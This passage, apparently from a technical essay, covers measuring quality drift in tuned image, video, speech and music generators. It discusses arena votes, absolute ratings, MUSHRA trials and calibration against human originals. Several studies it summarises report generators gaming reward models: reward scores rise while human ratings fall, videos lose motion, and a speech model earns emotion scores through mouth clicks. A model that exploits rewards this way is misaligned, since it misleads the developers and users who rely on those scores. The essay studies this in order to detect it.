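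Smoothed photographs would allow the same check for texture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment*, report that reward models built on CLIP and the similar model BLIP score richly detailed images lower than they deserve. If such a model scored a smoothed portrait above the original while people preferred the original, the evaluator would have found both a drift that people dislike and a likely source of it.

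Fang and colleagues also built a much larger set of drifted pictures. For each of 189,490 photographs, they had generators make six pictures from its caption, raising the guidance scale each time. This setting controls how strictly a generator follows the prompt, and high values also tend to exaggerate colour and contrast. This gives a useful range of distortion, but each picture is new rather than an edit of the photograph, so a vote between the two would again reflect content as well as colour. The researchers also ordered the training set on the assumption that a higher setting always means less natural colour. They had people rate a smaller set of 6,690 pictures to check the measure they trained on the larger one.

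Developers also alter pictures when they train reward models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. During training, the developers randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the model would depend less on them. This may make the model favour colour less, but it can't train the model to recognise how much colour people want, because nobody voted again on the altered pictures.

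### Why the photograph has to compete

An evaluator might hope to expose a shared drift just by showing voters a photograph next to A and B. Image compression tests often do this. People see the original between two distorted versions and say which one looks more like it. Men et al. call this a baseline triplet comparison.

Showing voters a real photograph beside pictures A and B doesn't help when both have drifted equally. If the photograph has a chroma of 20 and A and B both have 28, neither is closer to it. The photograph does show voters how strong the colours should be, so it may help them notice a small difference between A and B. But they still have to choose one, and can't answer that both are wrong. Pictures with opposite faults can also be equally far from the photograph. A chroma of 12 is as far from 20 as 28 is, though the two pictures would look very different.

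Votes can reflect the drift that both generators share only if voters can choose the photograph. The evaluator can pair the photograph with A and then with B, as Ye and colleagues did. Alternatively, people can make an absolute judgement by rating how far each generated picture is from the photograph.

A different triplet can also show that two generators share a trait. Men and colleagues describe a general version in which any of the three pictures can go in the middle. If A's picture is in the middle, voters say whether B's picture or the photograph looks more like it. If most choose B's, A and B share something that the photograph lacks. It could be the colour, but it could also be a centred subject or a tidy background, and the voters haven't said whether they mind it.

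Men and colleagues made slight distortions easier to judge by exaggerating the artefact, enlarging the picture, making the distortion flicker, or combining these methods, which they call boosting. They collected more than 1.7 million responses to pictures with up to 30 levels of distortion, spread over three just noticeable differences. Boosting generally let people distinguish finer levels, so the same accuracy took fewer judgements.

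To exaggerate an artefact, a computer needs the same picture with and without it. If a pixel has the value r in the original and x in the distorted version, then

boosted value = r + k(x − r)

where k = 2 doubles the difference. A flickering display, which switches quickly between the two versions, needs the same kind of match. With A's portrait and an unrelated photograph, the whole picture would appear to jump. Boosting therefore suits corrected copies and photographs with added drift, where every edge stays in place.

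Boosting the smoothing could show an evaluator how much of it people can detect, and help space the levels evenly for a later test. It can't show how much they mind, because people don't normally look at portraits with the waxiness doubled. Measuring that requires votes on the pictures at their normal size and strength. Boosting also doesn't fix the comparison with a photograph in the middle, since two equal drifts are still equal when doubled.

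Very large differences are also hard to measure with votes. Men and colleagues cite evidence that people can't reliably judge differences above about 1.5 just noticeable differences, or a majority of about 84%. If photographs beat a generator 96% of the time, it is clearly far behind, but the votes give only a rough idea of how far. Comparing a series of copies, each with a little more of the drift than the last, gives a better estimate.

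### What else can decide the vote

Every added image can win or lose for reasons unrelated to the drift. Some of these reasons leave signs that the evaluator can look for.

| Added picture | What may decide the vote instead | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Details missing from the caption, or a better photographer | Photographs from a second collection win much more or less often |
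| Photograph | Higher resolution or different compression | The result changes when all pictures have the same size and file settings |
| Photograph | A watermark, signature or date stamp, or a picture the judge has seen before | Marked or well-known photographs win at a different rate from the rest |
| Untuned checkpoint | Better prompt-following or a new layout after tuning | The result changes when only correct, similarly composed pairs remain |
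| Corrected copy | Damage from editing or from saving the file again | A copy that went through the same software without any correction loses to the original |
| Photograph with added drift | The wrong kind of drift, such as blur instead of waxiness | Viewers call it out of focus, or its measurements don't match the generator's |

Resizing all the images to match requires care, because a large photograph can look crisper than a generated picture even after both are shrunk, but shrinking them too far removes the texture being compared. The pictures in the *TRIG* study were large enough to show whether fur looked right, but at 256 pixels across, a face shows no pores even if its skin isn't waxy.

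Voters can infer from a stock agency's watermark that a picture is probably a photograph, which may help it on realism and hurt it on preference. Cropping the watermark out changes the composition, so it is better to leave that photograph out of the test. Voters may also recognise the generated image by a logo in the corner or garbled letters on a shop sign. An AI judge may have been trained on popular stock photographs.

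Xu, Cui and colleagues included two collections of photographs as a check, since people with no bias should find them equally realistic. If one collection clearly beats the other, voters are responding to something other than whether the images are real.

The evaluator can also use cancellation to measure the effect of a single flaw. Suppose A wins 20% of votes against a set of portrait photographs, partly because its skin is waxy and partly because the photographs have better composition. An editor smooths the skin in the photographs until it matches A's, and new voters compare the edited photographs with the same pictures from A. If A now wins 38%, its log-odds have risen by 0.9, which is how much the waxy skin had lowered them. The better composition cancels out because it counted equally in both votes, and so would a watermark. If A still wins only 20%, either its skin isn't why it loses,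 or the smoothed photographs don't look waxy in the way that A's portraits do.

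## Asking for absolute judgements

An evaluator can also keep the same pictures but, instead of asking people to pick the better of two waxy portraits, ask them to rate each one from 1 to 5 or say whether they would accept it at all. A shared drift doesn't automatically cancel out of these answers, because a rater who dislikes waxy skin can give both portraits a 2. But raters may get their idea of a 2 from the other pictures in the test.

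### Ratings that fell while reward scores rose

In September 2025, Shen and colleagues published an evaluation in which people rated FLUX.1-dev and several versions of it that the team had tuned on the reward model HPSv2.1 by different methods. ReFL and DRaFT-LV calculate directly how to adjust the generator, but only for the last steps of making a picture. DanceGRPO works by trial and error. SRPO, the team's own method, scores each picture twice, once with words for a wanted quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one. It rewards the difference between the two scores, so if the reward model gives strong colour a higher score whatever the wording, that bias should largely cancel out.

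The evaluation used 500 prompts, 125 from each of four categories, and involved ten trained annotators and three experts. For each prompt, five annotators rated the pictures Excellent, Good, Pass or Fail on match to the prompt, realism, detail and aesthetics. A picture earned Excellent overall only if it was Excellent in every respect.

| Version | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent for realism | Excellent for aesthetics | Excellent overall |
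|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (original) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all scored higher than the original model on HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward, but they received fewer overall ratings of Excellent. SRPO received more than five times as many of these ratings as the original model, although the two had the same HPSv2.1 score.

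Going by these ratings, DRaFT-LV would probably come first and ReFL last in an arena with only ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO, and no number of votes would show that people had rated the original above all three. If people call a picture Excellent when its quality passes a fixed bar, and all three versions lost another 0.9 in log-odds, their Excellent rates would fall to 1.3% for ReFL, 2.0% for DRaFT-LV and 1.5% for DanceGRPO, but the votes between them would stay the same.

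ReFL's 3.1% shows a decline, though, only because the same annotators gave the original 5.3%. On its own, it would just be a low number on a strict scale. Head-to-head votes between ReFL and the original could also have shown a decline.

Some of the differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance. If all five annotators rated every picture, each version received 2,500 ratings, and a rate near 5% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points even if those ratings were independent. Chance could easily explain DRaFT-LV's fall of 0.6 points, but it is unlikely to explain ReFL's fall of 2.2 points.

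Drift also doesn't explain the whole fall. An overall Excellent also required a close match to the prompt, and all three versions scored lower than the original on GenEval, an automatic test of prompt-following. The realism ratings are better evidence of drift, and they fell for ReFL and DanceGRPO but not for DRaFT-LV.

Shen and colleagues were evaluating their own method, SRPO. Their guide for annotators listed oily surfaces, over-saturated colours and overly even texture as faults, all of which SRPO is meant to avoid. They also wrote the code for the ReFL and DRaFT-LV versions. Another team might find a smaller gap between SRPO and the rest. Direct-Align, the team's simpler method without the paired prompts, also earned fewer overall Excellents than the original, at 3.9%, which is less flattering for the team but makes SRPO look better.

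The scale was also partly relative. Under the guide, annotators were supposed to compare each picture with the others for realism and detail, and lower its rating by one level for each fault it had relative to them. An obvious fault meant a Fail. If every picture had been slightly and equally oily, an annotator following the comparison rule would have had no reason to lower any rating. The SRPO pictures may have made the oiliness of the others easier to see.

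### When raters stretch the scale

Raters also compare the items in a test without being told to. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied people's tendency to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the samples are.

They began with an earlier listening test of 187 systems, which covered more than a decade of synthetic speech and included some natural recordings. They ranked the systems by MOS and ran four new tests on the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. Two hundred native English speakers took part, each in only one test, and rated samples from "very bad" to "very good".

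In the original test, no listener gave the lowest rating to any sample from the top 11 systems. When new listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave the lowest rating many times. The MOS of the worst system fell by 1.28 points, although its recordings were the same. The largest gain for any system in the new tests was only 0.15 points.

Taken to its extreme, this habit would make ratings as blind as votes. Suppose listeners always gave the worst sample a 1 and the best a 5, and spaced the others evenly by quality. A sample of quality q would then get

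rating = 1 + 4 × (q − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

If a drift lowers every sample's quality by the same amount, that amount cancels in both differences, and every rating stays the same.

Real listeners did not rate samples purely by comparison with each other. In the test with only 11 systems, they gave high ratings more often than low ones even though they hadn't heard the poor systems, so they must have kept some standard of their own. Suppose half of a picture's rating reflects such a fixed standard and half reflects how it compares with the others in the test. A drift that made every picture a full point worse by the fixed standard would then lower the MOS by half a point.

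Cooper and Yamagishi removed the worst systems from their tests rather than giving every system the same fault, so they didn't measure how much of a shared drift ratings would miss. In their narrowest test, five of the 11 systems were natural speech, which gave listeners good examples to judge the others by. A test of only tuned generators has no such examples, so its ratings might miss more. Including photographs should help by providing them.

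Developers still have a good reason to run narrow tests, because they separate the best systems more clearly. Among the 55 possible pairs of the top 11 systems, the original test found a statistically significant difference in only two pairs, while the narrowest test found one in 25 pairs. But the narrow range also makes the ratings less useful for measuring how good the whole group is.

The range can also narrow over time without anyone intending it. Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a speech generator, had a MOS of 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. The three tests differed in listeners, training data and much else, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but better competitors may explain part of the fall. Similarly, a steady MOS for each year's newest image generators wouldn't show that their drift had stayed the same.

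An easy check is to analyse each person's first rating separately, since no earlier picture in the test can have affected it. This takes many raters, and they will still remember pictures they have seen elsewhere.

### When neither output is good enough

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgement made during a paired comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe it with a threshold. Let qA and qB be the quality of the two outputs as a voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then the voter rejects both if

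max(qA, qB) < r

In other words, the voter rejects both when even the better one falls short. Otherwise, ties aside, the voter picks the better one.

If a shared drift lowers both outputs by d, the condition becomes

max(qA, qB) − d < r, or max(qA, qB) < r + d

Here d doesn't cancel. A shared drift has the same effect on rejections as voters raising their threshold by d.

The size of the effect depends on how voters' reactions vary. The Bradley–Terry model follows if reactions to each picture vary independently according to the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Under that assumption, if a share s of voters would reject both pictures without the drift, the share with it is

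s^(e^(−d))

Suppose 10% of voters would reject both A's and B's portraits if the skin looked natural. If waxy skin lowers each portrait's quality by 0.9, about 39% would reject both. Of the voters who still choose one, 55% pick A, exactly as before, so the ranking doesn't change.

Real reactions to similar portraits are correlated, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the exact figure. A bigger problem is that rejections can also rise because voters have changed.

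Chen and colleagues found that chatbot voters did change. They analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of chatbots whose versions had stayed the same. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for a given pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

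Between January and August 2024, when most of the votes came in, rejections rose by about 14 points. Over the same months, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen during 2023, but there were far fewer votes then.

The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and for changes to the site. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, as far as network addresses can identify them. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The data can't show whether voters demanded more or noticed more faults. They also cover only chatbots and stop in August 2024, so the size of any similar change among people judging images is unknown.

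Even a steady rejection rate can therefore mislead. Across the whole site, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the chatbots had improved so much that an average one from the end of the period had an expected score of 78% against an average one from the start.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this using 18 old chatbots in the pool that had not changed. For each one, they estimated how rejections changed from month to month in pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the chatbot's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

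An image arena could do this more strictly by saving pairs of finished pictures and mixing them in with new ones. Saved pictures stay the same, whereas an old generator still has to answer new prompts. Suppose that between January and July, rejections rise from 20% to 32% for new pictures and from 15% to 21% for saved ones. About 6 points of the 12-point rise for new pictures reflect a change in the voters, and the other 6 suggest that the new pictures got worse by the January standard. The cause could be a shared drift or anything else that both generators now do worse, such as drawing hands.

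The saved pictures should include some that show the suspected drift and some that don't. If people grow tired of strong colour, they will judge vivid pictures more harshly, but not natural ones. An evaluator who had saved only natural pictures would then mistake this change in taste for a change in the generators.

On Chatbot Arena, a voter who rejects both answers doesn't say which was better, and the extra rejections replaced votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability in every comparison. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also recommend forced choices, because ties complicate the analysis. For pictures, a voter could first pick A or B and then say whether each one is good enough to use. The choices would give the ranking, and the second question would keep the information that leaderboards lose if they score a rejection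 as half a win for each side.

Asking whether a picture is acceptable won't show what is wrong with it. Asking whether the skin looks natural would, but it also tells people where to look, and they may object to something they would otherwise have ignored. The specific question should therefore come last, after people have chosen a picture and judged whether each is acceptable.

### Are ratings too noisy?

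The usual objection to ratings is that they are less precise than paired votes. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, use a model that shows part of the reason:

rating = quality of the picture + leniency of the rater + random error

A strict rater marks every picture down. Because this lowers both pictures in a pair equally, comparing them cancels out the strictness and makes votes more precise. For the same reason, the comparison also cancels out any drift that both generators share, so votes can't detect it.

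Absolute ratings do lose precision compared with paired comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that in image and video tests, people generally confused quality levels more often when rating than when comparing pairs, though the difference depended on the task. In simulations based on how long people took to answer, paired comparisons gave better estimates on average for the same effort.

AI judges show a larger gap. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, had vision-language models score outputs one at a time and also choose between pairs, then checked the results against people's choices. One open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, agreed with people more often in every task when it compared pairs:

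| Task | Agreement when scoring one at a time | Agreement when comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing, on the EditScore-Bench test | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation, on the VideoGen-RewardBench test | 57.0% | 61.5% |

The same model was also more consistent over five repeated runs when it compared pairs. For seven image-editing generators, rankings from single scores correlated at 0.36 with Arena's human leaderboard, while rankings from paired comparisons correlated at 0.86. But the single scores came from GPT-4.1 and the paired judgements from Qwen3-VL 8B, so both the judge and the question differed.

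These results are a good reason to use pairs when ranking generators with an AI judge. But they don't show whether the judge can detect a shared drift, because Li and colleagues measured success by agreement with people's paired choices. Suppose two judges score pictures alike, except that one correctly takes a point off every oversaturated picture and the other ignores colour. If all the pictures are equally oversaturated, both judges pick the same winners and get the same accuracy.

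An AI judge's rejections may also be less informative than a person's. When Li and colleagues allowed the judge to declare a tie, it did so in nearly 40% of the pairs in which people had chosen a winner. It might use a "both are bad" option in the same way, to avoid difficult choices, so a developer should compare its rejections with people's before relying on them.

Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, compared the two kinds of question with people. They studied super-resolution software, which enlarges an image and fills in the missing detail. For a pilot, they took five enlarged versions of each of ten images and collected at least 20 judgements per picture or pair in each of three ways:

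- In full-reference rating, people saw the original beside the enlarged version and rated the version from "very poor quality compared to the reference" to "better than the reference".
- In no-reference rating, people saw only the enlarged version and rated it from "very poor" to "excellent".
- In paired voting, people chose the better of two versions of the same image.

The researchers converted the votes to Bradley–Terry scores and checked how closely each set of ratings could reproduce them. The no-reference ratings came closer, so the researchers used them for the full collection of 14,000 pictures. They cautioned that such a small pilot doesn't establish that no-reference ratings are better in general.

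The pilot also couldn't test for shared drift. For each original image, the researchers fitted a separate curve:

paired-vote score = a × (average rating)^b + c

Suppose all five versions of an image were equally over-smooth and raters marked them all down. The paired-vote scores wouldn't change, and a different value of c could offset most of the drop in ratings. Fitting three numbers to only five pictures also makes a close match fairly easy to get. Full-reference ratings may still be the better choice for finding drift, because raters compare each picture directly with the original. For a generated picture, a photograph with the same caption could serve as a rough substitute for the original.

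Extra ratings can reduce the noise. In the same pilot, average scores from 13 ratings per picture ranked the pictures almost exactly as the baseline of at least 20 ratings did (correlation 0.983), though some of that agreement is automatic if the baseline included the same 13 ratings.

To find a shared drift, an evaluator needs only the average rating over many pictures, which is easier to measure than the quality of each one. Suppose single ratings vary by about 1 point and five people rate each of 400 pictures. Random error in the average would then be only about 0.02 points. Differences in raters' strictness matter more. If 20 raters do all the work and their strictness varies by half a point, the average could easily be off by 0.11 points. Having the same people rate pictures from the untuned checkpoint in the same session removes that error from the comparison. The difference between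 the two averages still includes any drift that tuning added, because the checkpoint's pictures don't have it.

### Putting ratings and votes on one scale

An evaluator can combine ratings and votes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fit both to a single set of latent qualities, on a scale where a difference of 1 means that a 75% majority prefers the higher-scoring item. Their code is public as *pwcmp rating unified*.

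The method assumes that people have the same underlying quality in mind whether they rate or vote. It treats votes as Thurstone's model does. In the version used by Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, ratings are related to latent quality by a straight line:

quality = a × rating + b

A third number sets how noisy ratings are relative to votes. The software then finds the latent qualities, a, b and the noise that make all the votes and ratings most probable.

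The straight line is a reasonable assumption for distorted video. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) collected ratings and votes on 60 compressed clips made from five originals. The average ratings and the scores derived from votes had a correlation of 0.93. The slope of the line differed between originals, but the results agreed better when people also compared clips of different scenes.

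Suppose people rate a set of photographs and the portraits from A and B, and also vote between pairs of these pictures. With invented figures, and a value of 2 for a, the result could be:

| Pictures | Average rating | Position on the joint scale |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.4 | 0 |
| Generator A | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| Generator B | 3.5 | −1.8 |

The 0.2 gap between A and B corresponds to the 55% of votes for A. The scale also shows that both generators are well below the photographs, which should win about 86% of votes against A.

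Without the photographs, nothing would fix b. If a shared drift lowered every rating by a point, the software could raise b by 2 and leave all the latent qualities unchanged. Combining ratings with votes therefore reveals a shared drift only if something without the drift is on the same scale.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues solved this by setting every undistorted original to zero. They merged four collections of images, with 571,215 paired comparisons and 27,676 ratings, and needed only about 6,000 new comparisons from 20 people to connect them. Setting originals to zero makes sense when every other picture is a damaged copy of one. But photographs taken by different people aren't equally good, so for generated pictures it is safer to set the photographs' average to zero and let each photograph have its own score. A generator could then score above zero if people like its pictures better than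 the photographs.

The votes also help correct for raters who stretch the scale. If people spread a few nearly equal pictures over all five ratings, a difference of one rating point corresponds to a smaller majority in the votes, and the software uses a smaller value for a. This corrects the distances between pictures but not their overall level, which the photographs fix.

An evaluator can test the result by holding back some of the votes between A and the photographs. If the photographs win only 60% of those held-back votes instead of the predicted 86%, people probably used different criteria for rating and voting.

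## Speech, music and video

Tuning can also change how a recording unfolds over time. A video generator may learn to make clips with little motion, a speech generator may flatten its intonation, and a music generator may repeat the same few patterns. The evidence is strongest for video. For speech and music, it comes from a few small studies that compare versions of one generator, so they can't show whether rival companies' generators share a drift.

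### Videos that barely move

Training a video generator on people's preferences can reduce the movement in its clips. For *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people which they preferred. In a typical pair, one clip was clean but nearly static, while the other had the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators often chose the static one. After the researchers tuned the generator directly on about 10,000 of these choices, its image-quality score on 419 prompts about human action rose from 56.3 to 61.2, but its dynamic degree, an automatic measure of movement, fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

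A change in movement alone affects which video people prefer. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took AI-edited videos and made copies that kept only every second frame and showed it twice, or every fourth frame and showed it four times. Twenty-five people compared the copies with the originals, and preferred the original in 96% of votes against the first kind of copy and 98% against the second.

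These results are compatible. Wu and colleagues' annotators accepted stillness because it came with fewer malformed limbs, whereas it offered Li and colleagues' raters no benefit. But repeating frames also makes a video stutter, and some raters may have voted against that. A generator that produces smooth slow motion might not lose so heavily.

Automatic rewards can favour stillness too. Li and colleagues tested a composite reward that combines match to the instruction, faithfulness to the source video and consistency from frame to frame. It gave its highest score to a copy with less movement, or none, in 97% of cases, partly because a frozen video is perfectly consistent. Movement fell by 61% when they tuned the video editor UniVideo on this reward, but rose by 19% when they tuned another generator, CogVideoX-2b, which they tested on only eight videos.

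Two other studies tuned versions of the open video generator Wan2.1. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned the small version on a fixed reward model. Its reward score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but most of the movement in its videos disappeared. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), two reward models reduced movement in the large version's videos and a third increased it.

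| Generator | Tuned on | Change in movement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | People's choices between clips | 83.7 to 72.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| UniVideo | Composite reward | −61% | Li and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-2b | The same composite reward | +19% | Li and colleagues |
| Wan2.1, small version | Fixed reward model | 68.1 to 27.8 | Su and colleagues |
| Wan2.1, large version | UnifiedReward-Flex | 58.6 to 70.8 | *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* |

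Software measured all of these changes. They show that a loss of movement is common but depends on both the reward and the generator.

Separate developers use the same video rewards. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), *KVPO* (2026) and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) all describe tuning with HPSv3, an image reward model, and a version of VideoAlign, a video reward model. LongCat's developers found that tuning with HPSv3 alone made their videos more static, so they added a reward for motion. They calculate that reward on a black-and-white copy of the video, because the model behind it gave higher scores to certain colours. All three projects reward motion in some way, which may prevent the drift towards stillness that HPSv3 would otherwise cause.

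There is less evidence that tuning smooths texture in video. In Su and colleagues' run, an overall image-quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.2, and their sample frames lost detail. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports style changes and visible distortions after tuning on PickScore or VideoAlign. Neither result isolates texture, so an evaluator would have to measure it frame by frame.

### Flatter voices

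The clearest case of a flattened voice involved a reward that was not based on people's preferences. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tuned a Korean speech generator mainly to produce speech that software could transcribe accurately. Transcription errors fell from 2.9% to 2.2% of characters, but the pitch of the voice varied less. In 596 blind votes, 27 listeners then compared nine systems, choosing the voice with the more natural pitch and flow. The tuned version came last with an Elo score of 754, while the untuned checkpoint scored 1,150. That gap implies that the checkpoint would win about 91% of votes between the two. Listeners could identify the flat voice only because some of the other systems sounded livelier.

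Tuning on people's choices worked better. Starting again from the checkpoint, Shin and colleagues ran three rounds of collecting 200 human preferences and tuning on them. The three versions scored 1,096, 1,190 and 1,064, and none fell nearly as far as the version tuned on transcription. The second version's 40-point lead over the checkpoint could easily be chance, because each system took part in only about 130 votes if they were spread evenly.

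Transcription rewards are common in tuning speech generators. Shin and colleagues list three other generators tuned on them, usually with an added reward for sounding like the right speaker, and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes the same combination. Several generators' voices could therefore have become flatter for the same reason. Confirming this would require measuring each generator's pitch before and after tuning.

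A reward for emotion can cause a different fault. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a speech generator learned to raise its emotion score by producing mouth clicks and harsh "p" and "t" sounds. Twenty listeners rated 50 sentences from each version of the generator on a scale from 1 to 5. Emotion rose from 3.27 to 3.65 after tuning, while naturalness fell from 3.65 to 3.61, well within the margin of error. The ratings confirm that the emotion improved but are weak evidence that listeners minded the clicks.

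*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a tuning method that raised scores for rhythm and intonation but made the generated voice less like the speaker it was imitating.

### Music with less variety

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tuned a generator of piano pieces on Audiobox Aesthetics, a model from Meta that predicts how much people will enjoy a recording. After tuning, the generator used more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of pitch and loudness. Fourteen listeners rated excerpts of about ten seconds from the tuned generator 1.22 points higher than those from the untuned one, on a scale from 1 to 10.

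The researchers then tuned the generator for five times as long and removed the penalty that kept it close to the original. The predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. Listeners had liked the moderately tuned version, but they didn't rate this one, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to the loss of variety.

Other results on variety are mixed. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that tuning an accompaniment generator for harmony made its playing less varied, and that an extra reward for resembling real music restored the variety. *TuneJury* (2026) describes picking the highest-scoring of 32 clips instead of tuning the generator. For two generators, the chosen clips differed from one another 39% and 66% more than ordinary clips did. They were also further from a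 reference collection of music, so style can change without a loss of variety.

The evidence on the sound of the mix is indirect. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) reports that adding a production-quality reward raised an aesthetic score from 7.80 to 8.33, while the statistical distance from reference music almost doubled, from 1.04 to 1.99. The music had become less like existing recordings, but an evaluator can't tell from this distance whether the loudness, the balance of instruments or the composition had changed.

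Listeners may still prefer a tuned music generator. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator ACE-Step using an AI judge's scores for seven qualities, including melody, rhythm and production. Seven listeners compared 30-second clips from before and after tuning, and chose the tuned one in 36 of 52 votes (69%). The 95% interval, which allows for differences between listeners and prompts, runs from 48% to 89%, so another seven listeners might have shown no preference.

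Even comparing a generator with human recordings won't reveal a loss of variety if listeners hear only one clip from each side. Suppose a generator answers every request for sad piano music with the same slow opening. Each piece may be lovely and beat a pianist's recording, but a listener who hears only one can't tell that the others start the same way. To detect the repetition, an evaluator has to play listeners several pieces made from different prompts and ask about the set as a whole.

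### Arenas for sound and video

Public arenas for these media work much like image arenas. On TTS Arena, hosted by Hugging Face, a visitor types a sentence and hears two unnamed voices read it. Music Arena plays two clips made from the same text prompt, and *MuseCritic* (2026) describes using Music Arena votes to test a reward model for songs. Arena and Artificial Analysis show pairs of generated videos. These sites compare generators with each other, not with actors, musicians or camera crews.

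*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a research arena for spoken conversation, included recorded human replies alongside those of ten AI systems. Human evaluators heard the user's side of the conversation and two unnamed replies, then picked the reply that better showed a particular ability, such as reasoning or recognising emotion. The human replies ranked fifth of eleven overall and sixth for handling tone and emotion. When three AI models judged instead, they ranked the human replies ninth, tenth and last.

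Evaluators also considered what the replies said, so these results don't mean that four of the systems had better voices than people. The scores also don't measure how large the differences were, because every contestant started at 1,000 and a single vote moved a score by less than 4 points, which keeps scores close together until a great many votes have been cast. But the study does show that a human recording isn't automatically the best item in a test, and that an AI judge may undervalue it.

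### Rating a voice against a human recording

Speech researchers often use a comparison rating to judge a generated voice against a human one. A listener hears two recordings of the same sentence, one generated and one human, without knowing which is which, and rates the second against the first on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 meaning about the same. Researchers reverse the sign when the human recording comes second, then average the ratings.

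If generators A and B both average −0.8 against the same human readings, listeners rate both below the human readings, even if they hear no difference in quality when they compare A with B directly.

The rating also reflects differences other than flatness, such as room noise and the actor's skill. To isolate flatness, the evaluator can use software to reduce the pitch variation in the human recording and have listeners compare the result with the original.

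### One MUSHRA trial

MUSHRA is a standard listening test, designed for audio compression, in which people rate several versions of one recording against the original. The name stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, used it to collect ratings for ODAQ, an open dataset of damaged audio. One of their recordings is of solo castanets, and the damage is noise that spreads around each click, as it can in compressed audio. A trial goes as follows:

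1. The listener plays the undamaged recording, which the screen labels as the reference.
2. The listener plays eight unlabelled versions. Five have different degrees of the damage. One is the reference again, now hidden among the others. The other two are low-pass anchors, copies without any sound above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz, which makes them muffled.
3. The listener switches between the versions and the reference as often as necessary and gives each version a score from 0, bad, to 100, excellent.
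4. A listener who recognises the hidden reference should give it a score at or near 100. Researchers usually exclude people who often fail to do so.

In Dick and colleagues' study, 42 listeners each completed 30 trials over three sessions, after a short practice. They scored eight versions per trial, giving 10,080 scores in total.

Because listeners score every version against the undamaged original, a fault that two systems share lowers both scores. The anchors help set the lower part of the scale, so that a score of 60 means roughly the same thing from one test to the next.

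But anchors also influence how listeners use the scale. Dick and colleagues trained 16 students who had never taken a MUSHRA test. The instructor played the low-pass recordings to all of them but told only eight that these were called anchors. Those eight later scored the low-pass copies more than 10 points lower when they were mixed with other kinds of damage, where they stood out as anchors, than when they were mixed with other low-pass versions. The other eight scored them about the same in both settings, as did 26 experienced listeners.

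The students who knew about the anchors tended to put them at the bottom of the scale and everything else above them, but they found the hidden reference just as well as the other students. One word in the training had therefore affected the level of the scores more than the listeners' ability to tell the versions apart. The groups were small, but the effect matters because measuring a shared drift requires accurate score levels. People also tend to stretch a rating scale to fit the samples. Both effects are reasons to compare scores with the reference in the same test rather than with scores from an earlier one.

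A muffled anchor does little to help listeners judge a monotonous voice, which can be clear. A human recording with half its pitch movement removed would be more useful, because it would show where listeners place monotony on the scale.

### When there is no original

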